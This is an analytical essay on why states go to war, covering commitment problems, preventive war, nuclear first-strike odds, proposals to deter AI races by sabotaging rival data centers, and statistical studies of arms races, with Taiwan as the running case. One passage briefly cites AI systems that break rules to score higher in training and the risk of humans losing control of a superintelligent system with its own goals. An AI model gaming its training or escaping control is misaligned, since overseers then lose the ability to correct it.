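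War leaves both sides worse off, since each gets 490 from it and would get 500 from an even split over ten years. The defender would gladly promise that split, but the challenger knows that from the second year the defender could cut the challenger's share from 50 a year to about 19 without provoking a war. A state that is about to become stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. This is the commitment problem, the second of Fearon's three explanations for war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's 2006 article as the standard example of how such a shift in power can lead to war between states that know everything about each other.

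The size of the shift matters, and so does the cost of fighting.

| Challenger's chance next year | Cost of war to the challenger | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 490 | 270 | War |
| 0.45 | 10 | 490 | 495 | Peace is possible |
| 0.2 | 200 | 300 | 100 | War |
| 0.2 | 500 | 0 | 100 | Peace |

Raising the cost of war from 10 to 200 does not make peace possible, because it also makes war less attractive next year. The challenger could not believably threaten war then, so it could expect nothing after the first year. Peace is possible only if war costs 400 or more.

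The defender can also reach its goal safely by going slowly. If the challenger's chance falls by 0.05 a year, it reaches 0.2 after six years without giving the challenger a reason to attack. But to do this, the defender must give the challenger at least 95 of the island's 100 in the first year, 85 in the second and 75 in the third.

Some of the build-up around Taiwan is slow in this way. Taiwan's proposed drone purchases are spread over five years, and the US Air Force's deliveries run until 2032. Slow delivery weakens deterrence in 2027 but gives Beijing less reason to hurry. A crash program like the one in the Hoover Institution essay would deter better once it was complete, but the risk of Beijing striking first would be highest just before then. A government could hide such a program until it was ready, but the drones would not deter anyone while they were hidden.

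The argument also holds only if the challenger has a reasonable chance of winning now. If Dennis Blair is right that China cannot conquer Taiwan, Beijing would not lose a chance of victory by waiting.

### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

The challenger in this example starts a preventive war, meaning that it fights now because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even though the rival has no plan to attack. A state attacks pre-emptively when it thinks the other side is about to attack, perhaps within hours.

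Pre-emption depends on an advantage in striking first. Suppose the balance of power is steady and two rivals evenly split something worth 1,000. If they fight, each loses 100, the winner takes everything, and whoever attacks first has a 0.55 chance of winning. Peace is then worth 500 to each side, attacking first 450, and being attacked 350. A side that trusts the other's restraint keeps the peace, but it attacks if it thinks the chance that the other is about to attack is more than one in three. Both sides can make this calculation, so when one side fears an attack, the other has more reason to fear one too.

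Scattering aircraft and drones across many sites, or sheltering them, reduces the gain from attacking first and so makes pre-emption less tempting. It does not remove a preventive motive, and may add to it if the scattered force is going to be much stronger in a few years. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon writes that American forces near China are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and recommends protecting American and allied missiles as nuclear powers protect theirs, by moving and hiding them.

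Writers on AI sometimes confuse preemptive war with preventive war. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival from developing AI that would be an intolerable threat in the future, which is usually called a preventive war.

### Germany in 1914, and some wars that did not happen

Germany before the First World War is the best-known case of this reasoning. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 but was recovering fast. An army program adopted in 1914 would have enlarged its peacetime forces by about 40 percent by 1917, and French loans were helping it build railways toward the German border. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, which depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. Foreign Secretary Gottlieb von Jagow later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief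 of the German general staff, told him that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still more or less win.

Moltke's fear matches the example closely. The shift was large and had a known date, and Germany would have had little reason in 1917 to trust a Russian promise not to use its new army. But Jagow wrote that he had rejected the idea, and historians still disagree about how much it influenced German decisions that July. Germany also wanted to support Austria-Hungary after a Bosnian Serb had murdered the heir to its throne, and many German officers were too confident of a quick victory. A pre-emptive motive appeared only at the end, when Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30 and Germany's plan, which relied on speed, left little time to find out whether Russia would attack.

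The timing is harder to explain. Germany did not attack in 1905, when it would have had better odds than in 1914 because Russia was losing to Japan and facing a revolution at home. Fear of decline may make leaders more willing to go to war during a crisis without leading them to start a war when there is none.

Other states have chosen not to attack a rival that was growing stronger. During Britain's naval race with Germany, Admiral John Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the Royal Navy destroy the German fleet in harbor before it grew any larger. The king thought this was mad. Britain could afford to build more ships than Germany, which was a cheaper way to keep its lead than war.

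The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

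The Chinese case fits the example well. Even with a few crude bombs, China remained far weaker than the United States, so the shift in power was small, and a war might have drawn in the Soviet Union. The Soviet case fits less well, because Soviet bombs would eventually end America's safety from attack. But the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an American strike, and many Americans thought it wrong to start a war, a consideration the example leaves out. Cases like these are easy to overlook because no war followed, and a list of only preventive wars would make the motive look more powerful than it is.

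### Why a nuclear power has less to fear from falling behind

China now has a second-strike capability, meaning it could retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. This makes a war far more damaging for both sides and limits what China could lose by letting the United States get ahead.

Before nuclear weapons, Fearon explains, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a weak state could be safe only if it had strong friends. North Korea has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion, even though America has thousands more warheads. Fearon compares the great-power wars of the past to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk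 of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

Chinese leaders could thus fall far behind in drones and AI without fearing an invasion of China. They could still lose any prospect of taking Taiwan, and the United States might use its lead to press them on other disputes. But waiting risks less for China than Moltke believed it did for Germany, which he feared would become unable to defend itself at all. A war to prevent China's losses could also destroy Chinese cities.

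A nuclear first strike would remove this limit only if it left the victim unable to retaliate. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an attack is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys all the rival's nuclear weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the cost of making the attack.

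Suppose the island is worth 1,000 to the attacker, which would lose 10 by attacking. If retaliation would add a loss of 1,000, the attacker needs to be only slightly more than 50 percent sure of success. It needs to be 91 percent sure if the loss from retaliation would be 10,000, and 99 percent sure if it would be 100,000. The loss of several large cities would surely be at the high end of this range.

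### Could AI find the submarines and missile launchers?

Nuclear powers protect their forces mainly by hiding them. Submarines stay at sea and trucks move missiles from place to place, so an attacker does not know where to aim. AI might help an attacker find them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes drones that watch for mobile launchers while software combines their pictures with other intelligence almost instantly. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean.

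Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. LawAI, a research institute, thinks he could be right, but that nuclear arsenals might be hard for even such an AI to defeat.

There are good technical reasons to doubt that tracking launchers and submarines would work well enough for a first strike. Horowitz points out that an attacker must track all the launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons, and hit them before they move. Underwater drones are too small to carry much power, and water blocks most radio signals, so a drone that found a submarine would struggle to report it. Monitoring even a few narrow passages would take a huge number of sensors and much better batteries.

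An attacker would also need to be nearly perfect. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would destroy all of them only about 37 percent of the time. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one software error could spoil the whole attack.

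Fearon adds that nobody could test such an operation in advance, so no government could know its chance of success. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer, even a quantum one. The defender can make the problem harder with decoys. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the defender could even put its missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior or China's Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

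Horowitz grants that the danger would be greater if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect. AI has advanced very quickly, but better software alone would not remove the obstacles he lists that concern batteries, communication and missile flight time.

However, even imperfect tracking can be dangerous. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed. He worries more about the pre-emptive problem, in which each side in an intense crisis fears that the other is about to strike. A war over Taiwan could produce that fear by accident. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so American drones that destroyed DF-26 launchers to protect ships and bases would also destroy part of China's nuclear force.

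The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that attacks by autonomous weapons on nuclear-related sites could prompt nuclear retaliation. It reports that India attacked such sites during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but a single case gives little assurance that future attacks would end the same way.

Countries might also react to better tracking by handing more decisions to machines. Horowitz argues that states become less likely to use AI in risky ways in their nuclear forces as they grow more confident that they could retaliate. A confident government can take time to check a warning, but one that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes may automate its warning systems, and a fault in those systems could start a war. It may also let local commanders launch without further orders.

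The evidence that states are more drawn to automating nuclear weapons when they doubt their ability to retaliate is suggestive but limited. The United States, which has reason to be confident in its ability, declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear torpedo. Horowitz connects this interest to Russia's weakness in conventional forces, which is not quite the same as doubting its ability to retaliate. Fearon's explanation supports Horowitz's theory better, because he thinks Russia developed Poseidon partly out of fear that American missile defenses would stop its missiles. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting than the United States does, but leaves this for future evidence to settle.

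If he is right, a program to track Chinese submarines could leave the United States less safe even if it worked fairly well. It would probably miss some, and China could respond by putting its remaining missiles on hair-trigger alert.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The commitment problem would be most severe if one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its rivals could never recover. Many people fear that superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give a country such a lead. The first country to have it might invent weapons that could defeat even a nuclear power.

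AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt, and Wang, the founder of an AI data company, propose that rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at dominating the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

A government would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or cause chips to fail, much as the Stuxnet computer worm attacked Iran's nuclear program. If that was not enough, it could openly attack the computers that run a data center's cooling or power supply, and then fire missiles at the building. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

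In the island example, sabotage gives the challenger an alternative to war. If it costs 5 and keeps the odds even, the challenger can expect 495 from a peaceful split, slightly more than from fighting. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country could not easily protect itself from sabotage. Building a large data center underground would take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

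In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would remain a stable deterrent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.) AI may help companies find and fix the weaknesses that hackers use. If governments could no longer sabotage a project quietly, they could threaten it only with missiles. One might then attack a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there. This kind of deterrence also works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. It would probably not last, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers build advanced AI without huge data centers.

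A government that threatens sabotage also has trouble convincing a rival that holding back will protect it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and nobody has agreed on the point at which a commercial project becomes a bid for domination. Because sabotage slows a competitor whether or not it has reached that point, a government would be tempted to use it too early. A rival that expected sabotage whatever it did would have no reason to hold back.

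Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject the idea altogether, because it could buy time for AI safety research and because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. They cannot say which risk is greater.

They do argue that countries should not race. Their model begins with a game in which a country scores 4 by racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the score for a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. These changes weaken the case for racing, since a country now does equally well either way if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Their argument against racing therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes the rival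 less likely to race.

### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

The danger of a first strike depends partly on how suddenly a lead could appear. Brundage thinks advances in AI could transform the balance of power within weeks or months, leaving no time to develop the understandings that kept the Cold War fairly stable. Fearon replies that a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, production and training. If he is right, military power would shift more slowly than AI itself advances, giving rivals less reason to attack.

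A rival's reason to strike first also depends on whether one country could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country slightly behind the leader might still be able to defend itself, and that spies could steal the leader's models. Delaney adds in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a superintelligent AI unwilling to help its own country disempower others would be a strong safeguard against such an advantage.

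Uncertainty of this kind can prevent war. Suppose the challenger for the island fears a breakthrough next year that would leave it with no chance of winning. Without the breakthrough, the odds would stay even. If the challenger puts the probability at 20 percent, waiting is worth at most 452, so it attacks. At 10 percent, waiting can be worth 496, so peace is possible.

Patell and Guest think the United States could usefully try to reassure its rivals, even though no promise would satisfy a rival that was certain of being crushed. A public pledge would have little force by itself. To be credible, the penalty for breaking it would have to outweigh the gains from domination, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. A new administration might also have different aims, and the same officials might change their minds once they had overwhelming power. But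 the United States would only need to reduce a rival's fear enough that war no longer seemed worthwhile. Any reassurance would have to cover private companies too, since Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a British-based AI laboratory, as part of American state power.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces, whichever country is ahead. A less vulnerable United States would have less reason to attack a rival whose AI was improving. The preparations would do less to reassure the rival, which might see them as an attempt to get ahead.

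Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to war. Many leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly. Leaders may not stay dismissive for long. According to the Arms Control Association, leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research.

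Taiwan makes the problem worse because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips. A Chinese government that feared falling behind in AI would have another reason to want control of the island, or at least to deny its chips to the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to become a war.

The three risks in their title are war, losing the race, and winning it but losing control of the AI. They point to systems that already break rules to score higher in training, and argue that people would have little hope of controlling a far more intelligent system with its own goals.

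China might believe an American promise not to use superintelligence against it and still want to stop the project, because the promise would be worthless if Americans could not control what they had built. No treaty about intentions could remove this reason for sabotage. The risk of losing control also gives both countries an interest in each other's safety research. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the United States and China could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason.

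## What the statistical record says about build-ups and war

Europe's great powers went to war in 1914 after years of building up their armies and navies. The United States and the Soviet Union built up their forces for four decades and never fought each other directly. Because these cases suggest opposite conclusions about whether build-ups lead to war or prevent it, political scientists have looked for a pattern across many cases.

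### Disputes that became wars

The modern debate began while Washington was arguing over SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been rising before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so the result was high only if both sides were arming quickly. By this measure, 28 disputes followed an arms race, and 23 of them became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

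Other researchers could not reproduce these figures because Wallace never released the measurements behind them. Multiplying growth rates, as he did, can make a one-sided build-up look like a race, since 50 times 2 equals 10 times 10. He also split the world wars into pairs of countries, so the First World War counted as many wars. These pairs were not independent tests of the effect of arms races. Once Germany was fighting Russia in 1914, Russia's alliance with France made war between Germany and France very likely, however fast either had been arming. One of Wallace's pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was almost over.

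Diehl (1983) replied in a paper with the same main title, *Arms Races and Escalation*, using a different index and a different way of counting cases. In his recount of major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970, 3 of the 13 that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, compared with 9 of the other 73. He concluded that build-ups had no apparent link to war, and his conclusion did not change when he allowed for one-sided build-ups or for differences between the two centuries.

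Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. Arms races were positively associated with escalation to war in every combination. When she applied Diehl's measure to a longer list of major-power disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed a build-up became wars, compared with 17 of the 204 that did not follow one.

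A recount from August 2025 uses newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals, meaning pairs of countries whose leaders regard each other as enemies. It finds war in 20 of the 95 confrontations that followed a mutual build-up and in 180 of the 2,229 others. These figures are provisional because the recount's measure of build-ups is unfinished.

| Count | Became wars after a mutual build-up | Became wars without one |
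|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| August 2025 recount | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Apart from Wallace's, the counts are more alike than one would expect from the argument over them. In Sample's test, 31 of 257 disputes became wars, or 12 percent. If build-ups made no difference, about 6 of the 53 disputes that followed one should have become wars, but 14 did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 10,000. By the same reasoning, Diehl should have found about 2 wars after build-ups and he found 3, a gap that chance would produce about 3 times in 10. War was roughly twice as common after a build-up in his count too, but he had too few cases to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

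These calculations treat every dispute as independent, but the world-war pairs are not independent of each other. Even so, when Sample removed the disputed pairs, her results barely changed. The world wars may therefore explain why Wallace's figures were so extreme, but not the whole link between build-ups and war. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending without war were between countries that fought each other within five years. That makes build-ups look more dangerous, although counting wars over a longer period also gives disputes without a build-up more time to become wars.

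Even so, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed a build-up in her count ended without a war. Most wars in the last three counts did not follow a mutual build-up, including 180 of the 200 wars in the 2025 recount, so arms races, if they cause wars at all, cause a minority of them.

### The disputes that never happened

All four counts include only disputes, meaning confrontations in which one country threatens, displays or uses force against another. They may therefore miss cases in which a build-up deterred a rival and no dispute occurred.

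Looking only at disputes can make arms build-ups seem dangerous even when they prevent wars. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals arm and 100 similar pairs do not. Among the pairs that do not arm, 50 get into disputes and 5 go to war. Arming makes most governments too cautious to start a dispute, so only 10 of the pairs that arm get into one. These are the most determined enemies, and 3 go to war. Arming has prevented two wars, but 30 percent of disputes became wars after a build-up, compared with 10 percent without one. A researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that arming triples the risk of war.

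This is a selection problem, because studying only disputes leaves out the cases where deterrence prevented one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, tried to solve it by looking for arms races among strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993, whether or not the rivals had a dispute. They could then test whether an arms race made a dispute less likely, as deterrence would predict. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. To check whether hostility between the rivals explained both the weapons and the wars, they also used a statistical model that treats getting into a dispute and going to war as separate steps, and the link remained.

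Gibler and colleagues' findings are the best statistical evidence against the idea that arming keeps the peace, and they fit the spiral model better than the deterrence model. But they concern races, in which both sides arm and neither may end up ahead, whereas the argument for American drones is that a lead deters. The findings would be a reason to worry if China matched every American purchase, but they offer much less guidance about a lead that China could not match.

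Disputes between unequal countries come a little closer to testing whether a lead deters a rival. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, found that mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major powers and between two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor power. The weaker country may have backed down because it knew it would lose, or the stronger one may have got what it wanted without fighting. But a major power's advantage over a minor one usually comes from its size and wealth, and better weapons may not have the same effect between countries that are otherwise equal.

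### Do rivals fight because they arm?

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample's first study by asking whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. If the link is direct, the weapons themselves make governments more willing to fight. If it is indirect, the build-up leads to war through something else, such as hard-liners who gain influence during it. If it is spurious, an old quarrel causes both the war and the build-up, since countries that expect a war have reason to arm for it. Stopping the build-up would then not prevent the war.

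Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) traced much of the link between arms races and war to long rivalry. Countries that have been enemies for decades are more likely both to race and to fight, so anyone who compares countries without accounting for their history will mistake some of the effects of rivalry for effects of weapons. In a review of this research, Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou report that later work on rivalry still finds that arms races play a secondary but important part in causing war. They add that Sample found a link before 1946 that did not depend on rivalry.

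Rival countries are more hostile in some years than in others. By one standard list, Greece was a strategic rival of the Ottoman Empire, and then of the early Turkish republic, from 1827 to 1930, a period that included quiet years as well as wars. If governments arm in the worst years of a rivalry, and wars also begin in those years, a comparison among rivals will still make arming look more dangerous than it is. This weakens Gibler and colleagues' result, although they treated disputes and wars separately to reduce the problem.

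Sample's historical analysis in *Anticipating War?* (2016) found that states do arm because they see a war coming, at least before wars over territory, but that they make their final preparations only after relations have been getting worse for some time. Earlier build-ups may have helped to worsen those relations, so even where governments eventually expected war, their weapons may still have contributed to it.

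Her study supports an explanation known as the "steps to war", which Senese and Vasquez (2005) set out and test in *Assessing the Steps to War*. According to this explanation, a quarrel over territory is an important source of war but seldom enough by itself, and the risk rises as the countries make alliances, get into repeated disputes and build up their forces against each other. The quarrel over Taiwan already has most of these risk factors, although the United States supports Taiwan without a formal alliance. If the explanation is right, a build-up in the strait is more dangerous than the same build-up between countries with no territory in dispute.

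### Military budgets since 1948

In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) studied military spending in 161 countries over 75 years, including those without a rival or a dispute. They counted a country as in conflict in any year when it took part in fighting that caused at least 25 battle deaths. They compared each country with itself at other times, allowing for worldwide trends and for whether it had been in conflict the year before.

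Without these adjustments, higher spending is associated with more war. A 12 percent rise, the average yearly change in either direction, is associated with a 1.9 percent higher risk of conflict. With the adjustments, the short-run link almost disappears. Governments that expect conflict tend to spend more, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. For that reason, Benmelech and Monteiro conclude that build-ups do not cause conflict in the short run.

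The result depends on the period studied, however. When they repeated the analysis using only the data available up to a given year, the link was positive until 1997, though it had been weakening since the 1970s. Many older studies of arms races used data that ended before then, which may be one reason their results are more alarming.

Over a longer period, higher military spending goes with slightly less conflict. Ten years after a 12 percent rise in spending, a country's risk of conflict is about 2 percent lower in relative terms. Countries in the data were in conflict in 26 percent of years, so the risk would fall to about 25.5 percent. A government that raised spending by 12 percent every year for ten years would more than triple its military budget and, by Benmelech and Monteiro's estimate, lower its risk by 8.3 percent, to about 24 percent.

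Deterrence is only one possible reason for this decline. Another is that governments spend heavily around the start of a war, and most wars are over ten years later. Controlling for fighting in the previous year removes some of this effect, but not all of it if governments start spending before the fighting begins. Benmelech and Monteiro warn against reading the long-run estimates as causal, but they argue that the most likely error understates the benefit of spending.

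They also found that when all the countries in a war spend 12 percent more, about 1.8 percent more people are killed in battle each year. A country that spends 12 percent more than it otherwise would loses 3.4 percent fewer of its own people in battle, but its chance of winning rises by only about half a percent. Larger budgets thus seem to affect a war's losses more than its result. In the island example, drones that raised the challenger's losses without worsening its odds of winning did not deter it.

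The selection problem also applies here, because wars that a build-up prevented have no winners or casualties to record. Countries whose spending would have given them an overwhelming advantage may be missing from the data because nobody dared to attack them. The true effect of spending on the chance of winning could therefore be larger than estimated.

### Rebels and rival states

The long-run benefit appears only in democracies, where a 12 percent rise in spending goes with a 3.6 percent lower risk of conflict. In autocracies, the same rise goes with a 0.84 percent higher risk, which is close to no effect. Benmelech and Monteiro count a country as a democracy if it scored above the median on an index of democratic institutions. They suggest that democracies arm mainly to defend themselves, while some autocracies arm to attack.

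In the country data, military spending has no discernible effect on wars between states, so the data don't support the conclusion that American spending makes war less likely and Chinese spending does not. The whole decline comes from conflicts between governments and other armed groups, mostly rebels, and among these it is clearest in countries with deep ethnic divisions. A larger army may well discourage an uprising, but that is little evidence of whether a fleet of drones would discourage the PLA.

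Countries were at war with another state in only 3 percent of the years in the data, compared with 24 percent for conflicts with armed groups. Because wars between states are so rare, any effect of spending on them is hard to detect, and the lack of a visible effect is weak evidence that spending has none.

To examine rival states, Benmelech and Monteiro also studied pairs of countries, checking whether their combined military spending was related to later conflict between them. They found no statistically significant effect on direct wars. They found an effect only when they included indirect conflict, in which one country fights the other's ally or supports its enemies, as China supported North Vietnam against the United States. With those conflicts included, an 11 percent rise in joint spending was associated with a 5.3 percent lower risk ten years later. Because the average risk for these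 pairs was only 2 percent a year, that is a drop of about a tenth of a percentage point.

The evidence for the paper's claim that military spending reduces conflict between states is fragile. It covers at most 61 conflicts, 50 of them between states, and includes only pairs of countries that came into conflict at least once between 1948 and 2023. Benmelech and Monteiro left out other pairs, such as Nigeria and Chile, arguing that they would never fight whatever they spent and that including them would hide any real effect. But this rule also leaves out any enemies that stayed at peace throughout because each was afraid to attack, and those would be the most successful cases of deterrence. The effect disappears when they include every pair.

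Adding the two budgets together also hides which country was ahead. If one country spends 90 and the other 10, the total is the same as if each spends 50. The study can test whether rivals fight less when their combined spending is higher, but not whether one country's lead deters the other.

### Better weapons and nuclear rivals

Spending statistics are even less useful for studying a lead in quality. In 1998 Crescenzi and Diehl urged researchers to rely less on military budgets. Nioutsikos and colleagues find that research on races in numbers remains poorly connected to research on races in quality. They also argue that researchers cannot use figures alone to distinguish an arms race from two simultaneous build-ups with other causes, such as a change in technology.

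Data on which build-ups ended in war can leave out how close a state came to starting one, as the naval race between Greece and the Ottoman Empire shows. Greece defeated the Ottoman fleet in the First Balkan War of 1912–1913, and the Ottomans responded by ordering two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive after the Ottoman ships. Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos and a senior officer, Ioannis Metaxas, began seriously considering a preventive war before the Ottoman dreadnoughts arrived. Then the First World War broke out, and Britain seized those ships for its own navy.

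In the naval race between Greece and the Ottoman Empire, a few ships were enough to make one government consider attacking. No attack followed, so a count of wars would class the race as harmless. Some studies find no mutual build-up at any point between Greece and the Ottoman Empire or, later, Turkey, despite this race and four wars.

Nioutsikos and colleagues use spending per soldier as a rough measure of quality, which would work badly for autonomous weapons. If an army replaced half its soldiers with cheap drones, its spending per soldier would be much higher whether or not the drones could find their targets. None of these studies measures how autonomous a country's weapons are, or whether its software is better than a rival's. They also cannot show whether leaders overestimated their own weapons, which researchers have had to study through experiments.

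Nuclear weapons make the older evidence even harder to apply to the United States and China. Sample found that the link between build-ups and war among major powers disappeared after the Second World War. This could mean that nuclear weapons made arms races safer, but major powers have fought one another so rarely since 1945 that a link would be almost impossible to find even if it existed. American and Chinese troops did fight in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but China did not yet have nuclear weapons.

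A war over Taiwan could be fought without either side using nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) tests the stability-instability paradox, the idea that rivals who feel safe from nuclear attack become more willing to fight with conventional weapons. The findings suggest that a more stable nuclear balance may reduce the risk of nuclear war, but only by making conventional conflict more likely. The reduction in nuclear risk is uncertain. If the paradox applies to Taiwan, China's growing confidence that it could retaliate against a nuclear attack would make it more willing to risk an invasion, and so harder to deter with American and Taiwanese drones.

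## Overconfidence in technology as a cause of war

A government that misjudges its own weapons can start a war that a better-informed one would have avoided, even when the balance of power is steady and neither side fears a surprise attack. New technology makes this mistake more likely because nobody has yet seen how it performs against a capable enemy. Figures on budgets and battle deaths do not capture such mistakes because they do not record what leaders expected when they chose to fight.

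### When both sides expect too much

Mutual optimism exists when two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning a war add up to more than 100 percent. At least one of the estimates must then be too high.

In the earlier example of the island worth 100, fighting costs each side 10. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, each expects a war to be worth 60 (0.7 × 100 − 10). The challenger therefore demands at least 60, but the defender offers at most 40, so they cannot reach a deal. If each side instead puts its chance at 0.55, each expects a war to be worth 45. Both would then prefer any deal that gives the challenger between 45 and 55 to fighting.

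In the general case, *V* is the value of the island, *c* is the challenger's estimate of its own chance, *d* is the defender's estimate of its own, and *a* and *b* are what each expects to lose by fighting. The challenger demands at least *cV* − *a*. The defender gives up at most *V* − (*dV* − *b*). No deal exists when the first amount is larger than the second, which happens when

*c* + *d* > 1 + (*a* + *b*)/*V*

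In the island example, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to as much as 1.2 without ruling out peace. War does not require both sides to think they will probably win, as Fey and Ramsay note in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). A challenger that puts its chance at 0.4 demands 30. If the defender is confident enough in its drones to put its own chance at 0.85, it offers at most 25, and the two cannot reach a deal.

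In the formula, whether a deal is possible also depends on how much each side expects to lose in a war. Neither side can put its chance of winning above 1, so the two estimates cannot add up to more than 2. If the two sides together expect to lose at least as much as the island is worth, a deal is therefore possible however confident they are. A long war between nuclear powers could easily cause losses that large. Mutual optimism is therefore most dangerous when leaders also expect the war to be short. Suppose that each side still puts its chance at 0.55 but now expects to lose only 2, because machines will do most of the fighting. The challenger demands at least 53 and the defender offers at most 47, so the deals that were possible before no longer are.

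### Should rational governments know better?

A careful government might avoid overconfidence by asking why its rival is willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to bet, the player with the higher number wins 1, the player with the lower number loses 1, and each pays a small fee.

Alice and Bob should never bet, however well they roll. A 4 is more likely to win than lose against a random roll, so Alice might think she should bet with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob thinks the same way, he bets only with a 4 or higher, so her 4 can at best tie, and a tie still costs the fee. Neither should therefore bet with a 4. Once both bet only with a 5 or 6, a 5 can at best tie, so they should not bet with a 5 either. If both bet only with a 6, they can only tie, so they should not bet with a 6.

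Governments keep secrets from each other, such as test results and war plans. A government with excellent test results for its drones should still take an enemy's willingness to fight as a sign that the enemy has good results too. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism will not lead rational states to war if they reason this way.

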